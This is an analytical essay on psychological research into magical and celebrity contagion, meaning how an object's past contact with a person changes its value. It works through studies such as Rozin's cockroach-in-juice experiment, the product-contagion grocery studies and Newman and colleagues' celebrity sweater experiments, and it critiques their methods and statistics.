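# Magical contagion and celebrity contagion: how past contact with people changes what objects are worth to us

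## The idea of contagion and the explanations that compete with it

Psychologists use the term magical contagion for the common habit of treating an object differently because of who or what once touched it, even when the touch left no detectable trace. For example, people treasure a grandmother's ring and refuse a murderer's laundered sweater. The source is the person, animal or substance whose touch seems to matter. When the source is a famous person, the effect is usually called celebrity contagion. Contagion is positive when contact with a liked source raises an object's value, and negative when contact with a disliked or disgusting source lowers it.

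The rise can be very large. In August 2024 Heritage Auctions sold the New York Yankees jersey that Babe Ruth wore in the third game of the 1932 World Series, when he hit his "called shot", a home run to center field that he had supposedly announced by pointing there. The jersey sold for a reported $24.1 million, according to ABC News' *Babe Ruth's 'called shot' Yankees jersey fetches record $24.1 million*. Two years later that was still the highest known price for a jersey worn in a game, well above the $14 million reported in CBS News' *Michael Jordan jersey from 1998 NBA Finals sets $14 million record*.

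The same shirt had sold in 2005 for $940,000, or $975,000 according to CBS News' *Babe Ruth's legendary New York Yankees jersey sells for $24 million*. Between the two sales, the main change was in what people knew about the shirt. In 2005 collectors could tie it to the 1932 World Series but not conclusively to Game 3. Authenticators later matched it to photographs from that day by details such as a small notch in the "N" of "NEW", and ABC7 News' *Babe Ruth 'called shot' Yankees jersey fetches record $24M* credits the match with an exponential rise in value. That probably overstates the match's effect a little, since other sports relics also set records in the same period. Still, bidders were clearly paying for provenance, the true history of the object. Yet part of the history they paid for may be false. Film and testimony suggest that Ruth made some gesture but did not point to where the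 ball would go, as the Los Angeles Times' *Does it matter if Babe Ruth 'called shot' in 1932 World Series?* (2024) recounts.

Suppose a tailor made a duplicate of Ruth's shirt, stains included, that no inspection could tell from the original. The two shirts would differ only in their histories. Anyone who would pay millions for the original and very little for the duplicate has a history-dependent valuation. Psychologists disagree about what the buyer in 2024 got that the duplicate lacks.

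### Sympathetic magic

The idea that contact leaves something behind came into psychology from anthropology. Edward Tylor, James Frazer and Marcel Mauss, writing in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, compared magical practices from many societies and thought a few principles underlay them all. Frazer called two of these the law of similarity and the law of contagion. Under the law of similarity, like produces like, so burning an enemy's image harms the enemy. Frazer described the law of contagion in *The Golden Bough* (1890), writing that things once in contact "continue to act on each other at a distance" after they part (quoted in Hong, 2022, *A cognitive account of manipulative sympathetic magic*). Mauss put it more briefly as "once in contact, always in contact". Frazer also described a Malay practice that uses both laws, in which the magician works the victim's hair and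 nail parings into a wax figure of him and then scorches it.

The thing that supposedly passes from source to object is called essence. Tylor and Mauss did not think that anything passes. They argued that the thought of a person's hair calls up the thought of the person, and the magician mistakes this link between two ideas for a link between two things. Hong doubts that this explanation is enough, because people seem to have little trouble telling a person from his fingernails. Anthropologists have also largely abandoned Frazer's broader scheme, in which magic is a primitive stage that gives way to religion and then to science, but the two laws are still in use.

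The laws of sympathetic magic reached American laboratories through the study of disgust. Paul Rozin and April Fallon, working with people around the University of Pennsylvania, noticed that people found good food inedible after a cockroach or a worm had touched it, even when no one could see or taste a trace. People also refused a realistic fly that they knew to be candy. *The laws of sympathetic magic* (Rozin, 1990) describes how puzzling these reactions were, and the relief of finding that Frazer had already described both, as contagion and similarity. From 1986 Rozin, Carol Nemeroff and others tested the laws on American students and found that principles Frazer had used to describe "primitive" thought applied to them too. Rozin and Nemeroff (2002), in *Sympathetic Magical Thinking*, point out that the laws suit experiments because an experimenter can easily vary contact and resemblance.

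### The features of contagion

Nemeroff and Rozin reviewed the results in a chapter of Rosengren, Johnson and Harris's *Imagining the Impossible* (2000). Much of their evidence comes from participants' ratings of imagined sweaters, on a scale from −100 (the worst feeling they could imagine) to +100 (the best).

Physical contact matters a great deal in these ratings. People felt much worse about a sweater that someone with AIDS had worn for a day, and that had since been washed, than about one that such a person had owned but never worn. But contact may not be necessary. *Contamination without contact* (Stavrova, Newman and colleagues, 2016) reports a similar reaction to objects that a person had designed but never touched.

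The amount of contact matters little, which Nemeroff and Rozin call dose insensitivity. Five minutes of wear significantly lowered a sweater's rating, and participants felt as bad about one live AIDS virus entering their body as about a million. The effect also fades little with time. When participants rated a sweater last worn anywhere from a day to a year ago, 54% gave the same rating regardless of the interval, and across the whole group 92% of the one-day effect remained after a year.

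These numbers are hard to interpret because people's reactions to AIDS mix fear of infection with moral judgment, which is partly why Nemeroff and Rozin chose it. Someone who finds one virus as bad as a million may only be thinking that one could be enough to infect them, which is a belief about germs rather than magical contagion. Evidence from sources that can't infect anyone would better support dose insensitivity and permanence.

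Negative contagion is also stronger and more common than positive contagion. Nearly all the American students in these studies reacted negatively to objects that a disliked or unsavory person had touched. Only about a third reacted positively to objects that a liked person had touched, even when they could choose someone they admired. Ethnographers describe the same asymmetry in Hindu India, where contact with a lower caste is considered polluting but contact with a higher caste has almost no effect. Nemeroff and Rozin suggest that this asymmetry evolved because few things are as beneficial as a deadly illness is harmful.

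Contagion can even seem to run in reverse, from an object back to the person it came from. In *Reversing the causal arrow*, Rozin, Dunn and Fedotova (2018) studied people's discomfort at the idea of someone they dislike having their hair or diary, even though they would never encounter the object again. This is closer to Frazer's magician, who acts on a person's hair to affect that person, than to infection.

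### The effect and the belief

These reactions can have more than one cause. Fedotova and Rozin (2018), in *Contamination, association, or social communication*, therefore distinguish contagion effects from contagion beliefs, which earlier work had tended to conflate. A contagion effect is the observed change in how people value or treat an object after a source has touched it. A contagion belief is the belief, explicit or not, that something of the source passed into the object. The belief is one possible explanation of the effect.

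One of their examples shows why the distinction is useful. The Canadian Armed Forces burned the uniform of a convicted serial killer, although they would usually have passed his equipment on to other personnel. This is a contagion effect. The people involved may have thought that evil had soaked into the cloth, but they could equally have wanted to spare the next soldier an unpleasant thought or to avoid bad publicity.

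Participants in laboratory studies often deny outright that they believe in contagion. They call their reluctance irrational but still do not want to drink the juice or wear the sweater. Nemeroff and Rozin describe this as a split between "head" and "heart", and they define magical belief broadly enough to include vague "as if" feelings. But if feeling that the sweater is tainted counts as believing that it is, the belief cannot explain the feeling. To be useful as an explanation, the contagion account has to predict something that the other accounts do not.

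### Four accounts

According to the contagion account, people value Ruth's shirt because at some level they think something of Ruth is in it. Ruth's granddaughter told CBS News that the stains on it might be mustard from his hot dogs, a detail that should excite a buyer who thinks this way. The account differs from its competitors in the weight it gives to contact itself. Fedotova and Rozin compare an English dictionary that Hitler owned and used with a brand-new copy of *Mein Kampf*. The new book is the stronger reminder of Hitler, and holding it would look worse to an onlooker, but Hitler touched only the dictionary. If people are avoiding his essence, they should avoid the dictionary and be willing to pick up *Mein Kampf*.

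The association account is simpler. The shirt reminds people of Ruth, and they value it because they enjoy thinking of her, much as a ring recalls a grandmother. This is the association of ideas that Tylor and Mauss described, without the magician's mistake. If the account is right, the effect should depend only on how strongly the object reminds people of its owner. Reknitting a disliked person's sweater into a scarf should make it less unpleasant, because the scarf no longer looks like the sweater, but washing it should not. If the effect comes from a material essence, washing should help and reknitting should not. The association account also predicts just as strong an effect when someone is alone with an object that nobody else would buy, a case where the market and reputation accounts give no reason to expect one.

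A perfect copy of Ruth's shirt is awkward for this account because it looks the same as the original, so it should remind people of Ruth just as much. A defender can answer that knowing Ruth wore the original makes the thought of him more vivid. That seems plausible, but then the reminder depends on what the owner believes about the shirt's past as well as how it looks.

In *Celebrity Contagion and the Value of Objects*, Newman, Diesendruck and Bloom (2011) tested both of these explanations against a market account in experiments on celebrity possessions. On the market account, a buyer may pay a great deal for a shirt simply because other people would. Chris Ivy, who directs sports auctions at Heritage, talked this way before the sale when he said that people had called the earlier buyer "nuts" and that the buyer was about to look "like a very smart man". If the buyer could never resell the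 shirt, it should lose its premium over the duplicate on this account but keep it on the other three. The account's weakness is that, unless the whole trade is a bubble, somebody must want the shirt for a reason other than resale. It also does little to explain why a person would refuse to try on a sweater that nobody is selling.

On the reputation account, people care about how others will see them for handling an object. Ivy called sports relics "a great conversation starter", and someone wearing a Nazi armband looks like they approve of Nazis. Being seen with the object should therefore matter more than touching it. Kupfer and Giner-Sorolla (2020), in *Reputation management as an alternative explanation for the "contagiousness" of immorality*, used this difference to design a choice between wearing the armband over the clothing, in view, and wearing it under the clothing, against the skin.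 People who fear for their reputation should hide the armband, while people who fear an essence should wear it on the outside so that the cloth keeps it off their skin. The reputation account also predicts that the effect will disappear in complete privacy, but Fedotova and Rozin note that people may also be signaling to an imagined audience or to themselves. If defenders of the account rely on this explanation too often, no experiment will be able to disprove it.

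A single buyer could easily have all four motives, so the dispute is over how much of the effect each one explains. The answer may differ between contact with a cockroach and contact with a baseball player.

### What the measures can show

Researchers have mostly measured contagion effects by asking people how much they would like an object or enjoy handling it, by asking how willing they would be to buy it, and by recording what bidders paid. Some also ask people directly about their reasons. *Does a "contagion effect" explain high valuation of celebrity items?* (Chambers, 2025) describes a plan to replicate the 2011 celebrity experiments with separate questions about desire for physical contact and about market demand.

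Ratings depend on how the question is asked. In one of Nemeroff's studies, participants imagined brief contact with a lover, a stranger or an enemy who had the flu. They expected the enemy's germs to make them sickest and the lover's to make them least sick, but their estimates of how likely they were to catch the flu at all did not differ significantly among the three. It is unclear which answer reflects what they believed, and a researcher who had asked only one of the questions would have reached a different conclusion.

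People may want to buy an object to keep it, show it or sell it, so willingness to buy doesn't isolate any one of these reasons. Auction bids have the same problem, and the price also depends on the few keenest bidders. Ivy reckoned that about a dozen people on his mailing list would pay $15 to $20 million for Ruth's shirt. A huge price is therefore compatible with the finding that most students feel no positive contagion. The shirt clearly shows that an object's history can affect its value, but its price may be poor evidence of contagion, even among the bidders. Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Explores Our Magical Belief in the Power of Celebrity* reports that in one set of auction records, the link between physical contact and price vanished for items above $10,000.

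The anthropologist Pascal Boyer raises a more general objection to inferring beliefs from choices in Cognition and Culture's *Do people ever engage in "magical thinking"?*. Suppose someone sees water poured from one pitcher into two glasses, one of them labeled "vomit", and prefers the other glass. Boyer argues that the word triggers a threat-detection process that ignores where the water came from. The person has no other reason to prefer either glass, so a slight push is enough to decide the choice. On this account, neither the person nor any part of the person believes that the water is bad. If they later call the choice silly or magical, they are interpreting a choice they have already made, so asking people for their reasons does not establish what they believed either.

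This explanation seems right for the glasses, where a person loses nothing by choosing the other one. It is harder to extend to expensive choices, because the price gives the buyer a reason to choose otherwise. A slight push does not explain why someone would give up $24 million for a shirt.

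## Experiments with real objects that people drink, wear or use

In a laboratory, an experimenter can give an ordinary object a history while people watch, then see whether they treat it differently. This avoids some problems with auctions. Nobody can resell a cup of juice they have already tasted, and randomly assigning people to different histories should balance out their other reasons for liking the object. Psychologists and marketing researchers have run such experiments with juice, laundered shirts, packaged cookies and a golf putter.

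### A cockroach in the juice

Most later work starts from *Operation of the Laws of Sympathetic Magic in Disgust and Other Domains* (Rozin, Millman and Nemeroff, 1986). In the best-known part, participants tasted some juice and marked how much they liked it on a 200-millimeter line. After telling everyone that the cockroach was sterile and safe, the experimenter put either a dried cockroach or a plastic birthday candle into the cup, took it out, and had participants rate the juice again. According to a chart in *Chapter 10* of an online psychology textbook, which is about disgust, liking fell from about 120 to about 20 for the juice that had held the cockroach and stayed at about 120 for the juice that had held the candle.

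The candle condition controls for two mundane explanations. People might like any drink less the second time they rate it, or they might object to a stranger putting things in their cup, but either reaction should have lowered the rating after the candle too. The candle does not control for disgust at seeing the cockroach. Someone who has just watched an insect go into a drink is probably still disgusted a minute later, and might give any drink a lower rating, including one that the cockroach had only been near. A third condition, with a cockroach held beside the cup, would have helped test this.

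Lee, Linkenauger and colleagues (2011), in *Putting Like a Pro*, describe a further step in which the experimenters poured fresh glasses of juice without a cockroach. Participants still found the kind of juice that had held the cockroach less desirable than the other kind. The contagion account has trouble explaining this, since the cockroach had never touched the fresh juice. The association account predicts it easily, because that kind of juice now reminds people of a cockroach. A defender of contagion could say that the essence spreads from one glass to every glass of the same juice, but then it is hard to see how an essence would differ from a reminder.

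Participants may also have doubted that anyone can make a dead cockroach safe. Two tasks on the law of similarity avoid this problem because they involve no insect. In one, participants ate a square piece of chocolate fudge and then rated more of the same fudge, shaped like either a disc or dog feces. They rated the disc at about 140 and the feces shape at about 100. In the other, they rated how much they would like to hold a clean rubber object between their lips. A sink stopper scored about 70 and imitation vomit about 20, although both were the same rubber.

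People who had just eaten the fudge had good reason to think it was safe, so doubts about safety are unlikely to explain why they rated it lower. But the tasks also make the juice result harder to interpret. If an unpleasant resemblance can lower a rating by 40 or 50 points without any contact, what participants saw and imagined may account for some of the 100 points that the juice lost.

The same paper extended the idea from insects to people. Participants preferred a laundered shirt that a liked person had worn to one that a disliked person had worn. Some later authors describe this result as a fall in the value of the disliked person's shirt, and others as a higher value for the liked person's. The disliked wearer probably accounts for most of the gap, because positive contagion is much weaker than negative contagion in Nemeroff and Rozin's sweater ratings. The shirts are useful mainly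 because a disliked person need not be dirty or ill, and washing should have removed any dirt. But a shirt also reminds people of its wearer, so the association account predicts the same preference.

### Sealed packages in a shopping cart

Rozin sometimes performed the juice experiment live. At a talk at the University of Pennsylvania, he dipped a sterilized cockroach into orange juice and asked who would take a sip. According to Time, nobody would, though refusing is also the easy choice in front of colleagues. Two marketing researchers in the audience, Andrea Morales and Gavan Fitzsimons, began to wonder about supermarket products. They surveyed 140 consumers and found that six of the ten best-selling nonfood items, including trash bags, cat litter and diapers, caused some disgust.

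*Product Contagion* (Morales and Fitzsimons, 2007) reports six experiments with undergraduates, nearly all with the same design. Participants walked up to a shopping cart or table, looked at a row of four products, and returned to their seats to rate them. One product was mildly disgusting, usually a pack of sanitary pads, and the target beside it was usually a box of chocolate chip cookies. The two products touched lightly for some participants and were six inches apart for the others. Both were new and in closed packages, so nothing could pass between them. The table shows how much participants said they would like to try or use the target, on average, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (very much).

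| Products and conditions | Participants | Six inches apart | Touching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pads beside cookies or notebook paper | 95 | 6.88 | 5.47 |
| Pads beside cookies, rated more than an hour later | 96 | 7.42 | 6.26 |
| Pads beside cookies | 193, with the next row | 8.22 | 5.71 |
| Tax software beside cookies | | 6.23 | 6.74 |
| Pads beside cookies and lard beside rice cakes, food in clear packages | 48, with the next row | 6.37 | 4.19 |
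| The same pairs, food in opaque packages | | 4.61 | 5.57 |
| Lard beside rice cakes, clear package | 99, with the next row | 3.46 | 2.00 |
| Lard beside rice cakes, opaque package | | 2.30 | 2.17 |
| Pads beside cookies, seen while rehearsing a number | 66 | 7.21 | 5.73 |

The gap between the packages provides a control that the cockroach experiment lacked. Everyone saw the pads, so the sight of them alone cannot explain why the cookies did worse when the packages touched. General disgust should also have hurt a box of laundry detergent six inches away on the other side, but it didn't. Morales and Fitzsimons had expected food to be affected more than notebook paper, because disgust is closely tied to the mouth, but the paper was affected about as much.

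Morales and Fitzsimons included the tax software to test whether any unpleasant product would have the same effect as the pads. In a pretest, students felt about equally negative about the two products, but found the software annoying and the pads disgusting. Contact with the software did not significantly change how much participants wanted the cookies. They conclude that only disgusting things contaminate, which fits the contagion account better than a general spread of bad feeling.

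The comparison is weaker than it looks because cookies that touched neither product scored 8.22 near the pads but only 6.23 near the tax software. Either the software made cookies less appealing from six inches away, which the theory does not allow, or the group that saw the pads standing apart happened to like cookies more than most people do. Cookies that touched the pads scored only about half a point lower than cookies that stood apart from the software.

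The same group stood out when participants then chose a cookie to eat, either from the box they had seen (Brand X) or from an unseen Brand Z with a slightly lower taste rating. When the pads stood apart from Brand X, 7.4% (4 of 54) chose Brand Z, and when they touched it, 23.1% (12 of 52) did. In the two tax software groups, where disgust was not an issue, 27.1% and 23.1% chose Brand Z. Contact with the pads may therefore have moved a few people to the other brand, but more than three quarters still picked the touched box. The lower ratings for touched cookies recur in the other experiments and seem fairly secure, though all six experiments come from one team using one method. The claim that disgust is special rests mostly on this one comparison between pads and tax software.

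When blue paper covered the cookies or rice cakes, contact no longer significantly lowered the desire to try them. Morales and Fitzsimons explain that people have to picture the two products touching, which clear plastic makes easy. But the paper also made the food less attractive when nothing touched it, and rice cakes that already scored 2.30 on a scale starting at 1 had little room to fall. The result with the first set of foods, which started from 4.61, is more persuasive.

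If visibility does matter, the participants' reactions look less like a considered belief about transfer. Someone who believed that something could leave a closed pack of pads and pass through clear plastic into a cookie would have little reason to expect a sheet of paper to stop it. But a reaction to an unpleasant mental image should weaken when the image is harder to form.

Morales and Fitzsimons nevertheless favor contamination over association, and they offer two further pieces of evidence. In the first, participants estimated the fat in the rice cakes on a ten-point scale. When the rice cakes were in clear packages, the estimate rose from 2.21 to 3.67 if the lard touched them. Calorie estimates did not change, as if the rice cakes had taken on only the lard's most offensive property. But participants gave rice cakes wrapped in blue paper a fat rating of 3.63 even when they touched nothing.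 The clear packages may have made the rice cakes look especially lean, and the lard may merely have spoiled that impression.

The second piece of evidence is a memory test in which participants listed all the products they could remember. The reasoning was that a stronger mental link between pads and cookies would lead people to list them together. In the touching group 26 of 33 did so, compared with 28 of 33 in the other group. This is a poor test of the association account because most people listed the pair together even without contact, which left little room for contact to increase the number. The order in which people recall products also does not measure how unpleasant one product makes the thought of another.

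Participants in that experiment reported more disgust when the packages touched (2.86 on a ten-point scale) than when they did not (1.84). Once Morales and Fitzsimons took this disgust into account, contact no longer significantly predicted how much people wanted the cookies. Rehearsing a ten-digit number instead of a three-digit one made no difference, so the reaction does not seem to need much thought. That would fit Boyer's threat-detection process at least as well as a belief in essence.

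### A professional's putter

Morales and Fitzsimons doubted that positive contagion works through physical contact. They thought people pay thousands of dollars on eBay for things connected with celebrities mainly because of the association. Lee and colleagues tested whether a professional's equipment could improve an amateur's game.

The participants were 41 right-handed students at the University of Virginia who played golf and followed the professional tour, though one was later excluded after turning out to have no golf experience. Everyone used the same model of putter. The experimenter told half of them that their putter had once belonged to Ben Curtis, a well-known professional, and spent about 30 seconds praising his recent successes and asking things like "Isn't that cool?". The other half heard nothing about the putter's past. Each participant then looked at the hole from about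 two meters away, drew a circle on a laptop to match its size, and took three practice putts followed by ten that counted.

The students with "Curtis's putter" sank an average of 5.30 putts out of ten, compared with 3.85 in the control group. They also drew the hole larger, at 9.60 centimeters across compared with 8.75. The real hole measured 10.8 centimeters, so both groups drew it too small, but the Curtis group came closer. The two groups had not differed in golf experience or confidence before hearing about the putter.

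An extra putt and a half out of ten is a big improvement to get from a sentence or two about a club's past, and it is reasonable to doubt that the effect is that large. With 20 golfers in each group, a difference had to reach about 0.64 standard deviations to be statistically significant, and the difference in putts was 0.67 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval implied by the published averages runs from 0.06 of a putt to nearly three putts. Small experiments that barely reach significance tend to overestimate effects, because a smaller difference in the same experiment would not have been significant.

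The control group is also a problem. Its members heard neither the story about Curtis nor the half minute of encouragement that came with it, from an experimenter who knew which group each student was in. The experimenter's enthusiasm may have made students try harder, which could also explain why they drew the hole more accurately. Lee and colleagues suggest that thinking of Curtis may have led students to imagine successful putts, made the idea of skill more active in their minds, or raised their expectations as a placebo does. None of these explanations requires students to believe that something of Curtis was in the club. The experimenters could have told the control group, truthfully, that they were holding the exact model Curtis plays with. Both groups would then have had him in mind, and the club's history would have been the only difference between them.

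Kramer and Block's *Like Mike* (2014) partly separated these explanations. In a series of studies, people who touched an object that a high performer had touched became more confident, and those who rely heavily on intuition and feeling also performed better. In one case, described in Pacific Standard's *Literally Touching Greatness Can Increase Your Creativity*, the object had belonged to a highly innovative person and the gain was in creative output. Kramer and Block argue that their results count against priming, the idea that just thinking of a skilled person makes people act more skillfully. Greater confidence would not show that an ability had passed through the object.

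*Ghosts, UFOs, and Magic* (King, Burton and colleagues, 2007) offers a partial parallel to the restriction to intuitive people. A good mood and an intuitive style of thinking jointly predicted how much difficulty participants had in throwing darts at a picture of a baby. The parallel is only partial because the task tested similarity and involved no contact. It is plausible that people who trust their feelings would act on a feeling about a picture or a touched object. But an effect confined to one type of person takes a larger sample to establish than an effect in everyone, and researchers who look at several traits have more chances to find one that seems to matter.

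Lee and colleagues supported the placebo explanation with work by Lysann Damisch, who had reported that people perform better with an object they believe to be lucky, including a "lucky" golf ball. In 2014 Robert Calin-Jageman and Tracy Caldwell repeated the golf ball experiment twice with larger samples, and the people with the lucky ball putted almost exactly as well as everyone else. The objects differ, and golf fans may care about Ben Curtis more than students care about luck, but both experiments used putting to test whether a story about the equipment raises confidence and so improves performance. The failure to find a benefit from the ball in larger samples makes the putter experiment, with only 40 people, weak evidence that a champion's putter helps.

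*People generally do not believe in ability contagion* (Hedrih, 2024) describes how Kristan Marchak and colleagues looked for ability contagion in another way. They asked 70 children aged 4 to 7 to choose a pen for a drawing game, either President Obama's or one belonging to an unknown Mr. Smith. More than 90% wanted Obama's. The researchers then assigned the pens at random, and the children with Obama's pen drew no better and felt no more confident than the rest. However, Obama is not known for his drawing, so there was no obvious ability for the pen to pass on.

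The same team asked adults and slightly older children about better-matched objects, such as Taylor Swift's guitar. When participants could answer that two objects were the same, over 90% of the 36 adults said the celebrity's was worth more, but they generally expected both to help their performance equally. This doesn't directly contradict Lee and colleagues, because people might putt better without expecting to. But it suggests that adults can value a celebrity's possession highly without hoping to gain any of the celebrity's skill from it. People's preference for celebrities' objects seems much more reliable than any improvement from using them.

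### Acting on a contact that people know is harmless

Participants' behavior also shows the split between "head" and "heart". *Head versus heart* (Rozin and colleagues, 2007) describes them laughing at themselves, or almost apologizing, as they admit that they would rather not drink apple juice from a brand-new bedpan. This is good evidence against the simplest explanation, that people are just wrong about germs, because someone who thought the juice was dangerous would have no reason to apologize.

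It is less clear why they hold back anyway. Morales and Fitzsimons suggest that people overuse a sensible rule, since contact often does pass something on (a person who eats a lot of garlic smells of it). They cite research in which contagion effects appear only after about the age of seven, when children start to understand germs, and infer that people learn how contamination works and then apply the lesson where it does not hold. But a person can follow such a rule out of habit, without believing at that moment that anything has passed into the juice, and would give the same rating on the line either way.

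The size of the effect is uncertain for a different reason. Laboratory participants often try to give the answer they think the experimenter wants, a problem called experimenter demand. Someone who rates a juice, watches a cockroach go into it and then rates it again can easily guess what the experiment is about. Comparing the cockroach with a candle doesn't rule this out, because nobody would guess that a candle is supposed to ruin the juice. Morales and Fitzsimons's participants had fewer clues. Each saw only one arrangement of ordinary groceries, and few would have suspected that the experiment was about a six-inch gap. When the food was visible and the product next to it was disgusting, their ratings fell by roughly 1.2 to 2.5 points on a ten-point scale, a smaller share of the scale than the juice lost. Demand may explain some of that difference, but a cockroach in a drink is also more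 disgusting than a sealed pack of pads.

Nemeroff and Rozin had tried to avoid demand effects in 1989 with a task about eating. Each student read about either people who ate boar or people who ate turtle, and then rated their personalities. Students rated the boar-eaters as somewhat more boar-like and the turtle-eaters as somewhat more turtle-like, but *Chapter 10* calls the differences very weak. Food becomes part of the body, whereas the insect was only briefly in the cup, so this result cannot be used to correct the juice ratings. It does show that a small contagion-like effect can remain when participants are unlikely to guess the comparison.

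Nearly all the adults in these experiments were American undergraduates, and 93% of the golfers were men. This may matter less for the negative effects. Boyer rejects the magical interpretation, but in his Cognition and Culture essay he accepts that the reactions are solid and notes that many other researchers have replicated them, including in studies of child development, whereas the putter result has no comparable support.

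The form of the question may matter more than who answers it. *Head versus heart* compares ratings with how much people would pay to avoid an unpleasant contact, and finds that people show far less magical concern when they have to name a sum. The ratings may still be accurate, since a person can find the juice revolting and still be unwilling to pay two dollars to avoid it. But people give up nothing when they mark a rating on a line, so their ratings are a poor guide to what they would give up to get a different cup.

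## Questionnaires on the possessions of admired and despised people

Psychologists who study contact with particular people mostly ask participants to imagine the objects, because a dictator's sweater or the hairbrush of a participant's ex-husband is hard to obtain. In 1989 Rozin, Nemeroff and two colleagues asked Americans how they would feel about everyday things that a lover, a good friend, someone they disliked or an unsavory person had touched. Here too, negative contagion was more reliable than positive contagion.

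Questions about the belongings of people we know are a poor test of the contagion account. A lover's sweater brings back shared memories and an enemy's brings back old quarrels, so the association account predicts the same answers as the contagion account. Most people have never met a celebrity, so a celebrity's sweater brings back fewer memories, but it has a resale price, which a lover's sweater usually doesn't. The online casino GoldenPalace.com was the top bidder for a lock of Justin Bieber's hair. Science News' *Bieber fever and other contagions reveal some things about fame* suggests that the casino expected people to pay to see the hair, in which case it could have bid without having any feelings about Bieber.

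Newman and colleagues ran three experiments to separate these motives. They also thought a simple argument counted against the association account. If possessions are valuable as reminders, those of people whom nearly everyone dislikes should be worth nothing, but they do have value. *Revisiting celebrity contagion and the value of objects*, a plan by Chan, Jin and colleagues to replicate the 2011 work, cites the Unabomber's belongings, which sold for about $190,000, and one of Hitler's Mercedes cars, which sold for about $7 million.

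This argument is weak because it applies equally to contagion, since few buyers presumably want something that carries Hitler's essence. People can also value unpleasant reminders, such as the objects in war museums. Resale value is the easiest explanation for the high prices of villains' possessions, and one of the three experiments supports it.

### Fame and moral character

For Experiment 1, Newman and colleagues recruited 245 adults through an online database at Yale University and analyzed the answers of 217. They randomly assigned participants to six groups, each asked to name a different kind of living person. The person had to be either a celebrity or public figure, or someone the participant knew personally who was not famous. The person also had to be "incredibly moral", "incredibly immoral", or moral at times and immoral at others.

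Participants then imagined owning a sweater, a wristwatch or a pair of gloves that had belonged to the person they named, and answered the same questions about each object on scales from 1 to 9. Three questions measured how much they valued the object by asking how much they would like to own it, how likely they would be to buy it, and whether it was worth keeping. Two more were meant to measure contagion. One asked how much they would want to hug the person or shake their hand, and the other how much they would like to hold the object. Two others were meant to measure market value by asking whether some people would pay for the object and whether others would be impressed to learn that the participant owned it. A single question about how much they liked the person served as a proxy for association.

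The table gives the results as Chan and colleagues list them. F compares the differences between groups with the differences among people in the same group. In this experiment, F must be at least about 3 or 4 to be statistically significant. The number in parentheses is the effect size, roughly the share of the variation in answers associated with the difference between groups. The 2011 paper did not report effect sizes, so Chan and colleagues calculated them.

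| Answers about | Celebrity or not | Moral character | The two in combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuing the object | 11.42 (0.05) | 29.48 (0.22) | no effect found |
| Wanting contact | no effect reported | 66.55 (0.39) | 3.12 (0.03) |
| Market demand | 328.06 (0.61) | no effect reported | 5.08 (0.05) |

The list gives one degree of freedom (the number of groups compared, minus one) for both 29.48 and 66.55. It should give two, because the comparison is between three kinds of character, and the effect sizes are correct only with two. This small error doesn't change what the numbers mean.

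Participants valued an object more if its owner was famous, and much more if its owner was moral. Character also strongly affected how much they wanted contact, whereas fame mostly affected whether they thought other people would pay. Newman and colleagues inferred that contagion and market demand both contribute to an object's value, and that association does not seem to play a significant role. In their abstract, they also claim that measures of contagion "principally" explain the value of celebrity possessions. Supporting that claim requires a separate analysis of whether the wish for contact statistically accounts for the effects of fame and character on value. Chan and colleagues describe the effects in that analysis as weak or absent, and do not plan to repeat it.

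The larger problem is that the two contagion questions may not measure contagion. People would want to hug someone they like and admire, and would rather not shake hands with someone they consider incredibly immoral, even if they thought a sweater could carry nothing from one person to another. Wanting to hold an object is also hard to distinguish from wanting to own it, which is one of the questions about value. So the desire for contact could rise and fall with the object's value just because both depend on liking the owner. The first draft of Chan and colleagues' plan still called the measure contagion, but they renamed it "desire for physical contact" because they thought the old label did not describe well what the questions measured.

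Experiment 1 also did not vary how much contact the owner had had with the sweater. Participants did not learn whether the owner had worn it every day or kept it in a drawer, so the results can't show that contact made any difference.

The separate question about liking doesn't solve the problem either, because it doesn't measure how strongly an object reminds someone of its owner. Someone may like a neighbor very much without thinking of him when they see his old gloves.

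The market measure also covers reputation, because it includes whether others would be impressed to learn that someone owns an object. People can care about that without planning to sell it. The very large effect of fame on this measure is therefore unsurprising, as almost anyone would agree that some people would pay for a film star's watch and few would pay for a cousin's.

Very little in the experiment is specific to celebrities. Participants wanted more contact with moral people than with immoral ones, whether or not those people were famous. The evidence that fame matters to contagion is the combined effect of character and fame, shown in the middle row of the table. Participants wanted more contact with a moral celebrity than with a moral acquaintance, but less contact with an immoral or mixed celebrity than with an acquaintance of the same kind. This effect is only just significant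 (F = 3.12, p ≈ 0.046). Chan and colleagues made it one of the main things to replicate in their first draft. In the revised plan they instead test the separate effects of character and fame, which are much stronger but less relevant to celebrity contagion.

### A favorite sweater and an unopened box

Experiment 2 is the more useful test because it varied what participants knew about contact. Its 455 participants, also online, named either their favorite living celebrity or a living person they considered evil, such as a mass murderer or a fanatical leader. They imagined that a sweater belonging to that person was for sale on eBay and rated how willing they would be to buy it compared with an identical used sweater, in the same condition, that the person had never owned. Because the second sweater is a duplicate, the comparison directly measures history-dependent valuation. Participants also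 rated how pleasant it would be to wear the named person's sweater.

Each participant then read one of four further facts about the sweater and gave both ratings again. Two of the facts were about contact. The sweater had been a gift, and the celebrity either wore it often and counted it among their favorites or never opened the box. The other two were about resale. Demand for the celebrity's things was either high, so the participant could very probably resell the sweater, or very low.

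The table shows how much these facts changed the ratings. For contact, it compares the favorite sweater with the one in the unopened box, and for resale, high demand with low demand.

| Fact about | Rating | Admired celebrity | Despised person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Willingness to buy | F(1, 111) = 17.43 (0.13) | F(1, 118) = 2.69 (0.02) |
| Contact | Pleasantness of wearing | F(1, 111) = 12.46 (0.10) | F(1, 108) = 12.26 (0.10) |
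| Resale | Willingness to buy | F(1, 118) = 8.35 (0.06) | F(1, 108) = 21.24 (0.16) |

People became more willing to buy an admired celebrity's sweater when told that the celebrity had worn it often, and less willing when told that it had never left its box. These effects were reversed for a despised person's sweater. There was strong evidence that the effect of contact differed between the two kinds of owner (F(1, 219) = 16.77, effect size = 0.07). Good resale prospects made people more willing to buy in both cases.

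Most of that evidence comes from the admired celebrities. For despised people alone, the effect of contact on willingness to buy was small and not significant, with a p-value of about 0.10. (The 118 in that cell is probably an error for 108, which is the figure for the same people's ratings of wearing and would make the group sizes add up. The p-value is about the same either way.) So Experiment 2 does not show that contact with a villain makes people less willing to buy a sweater, although many summaries of the paper suggest it does.

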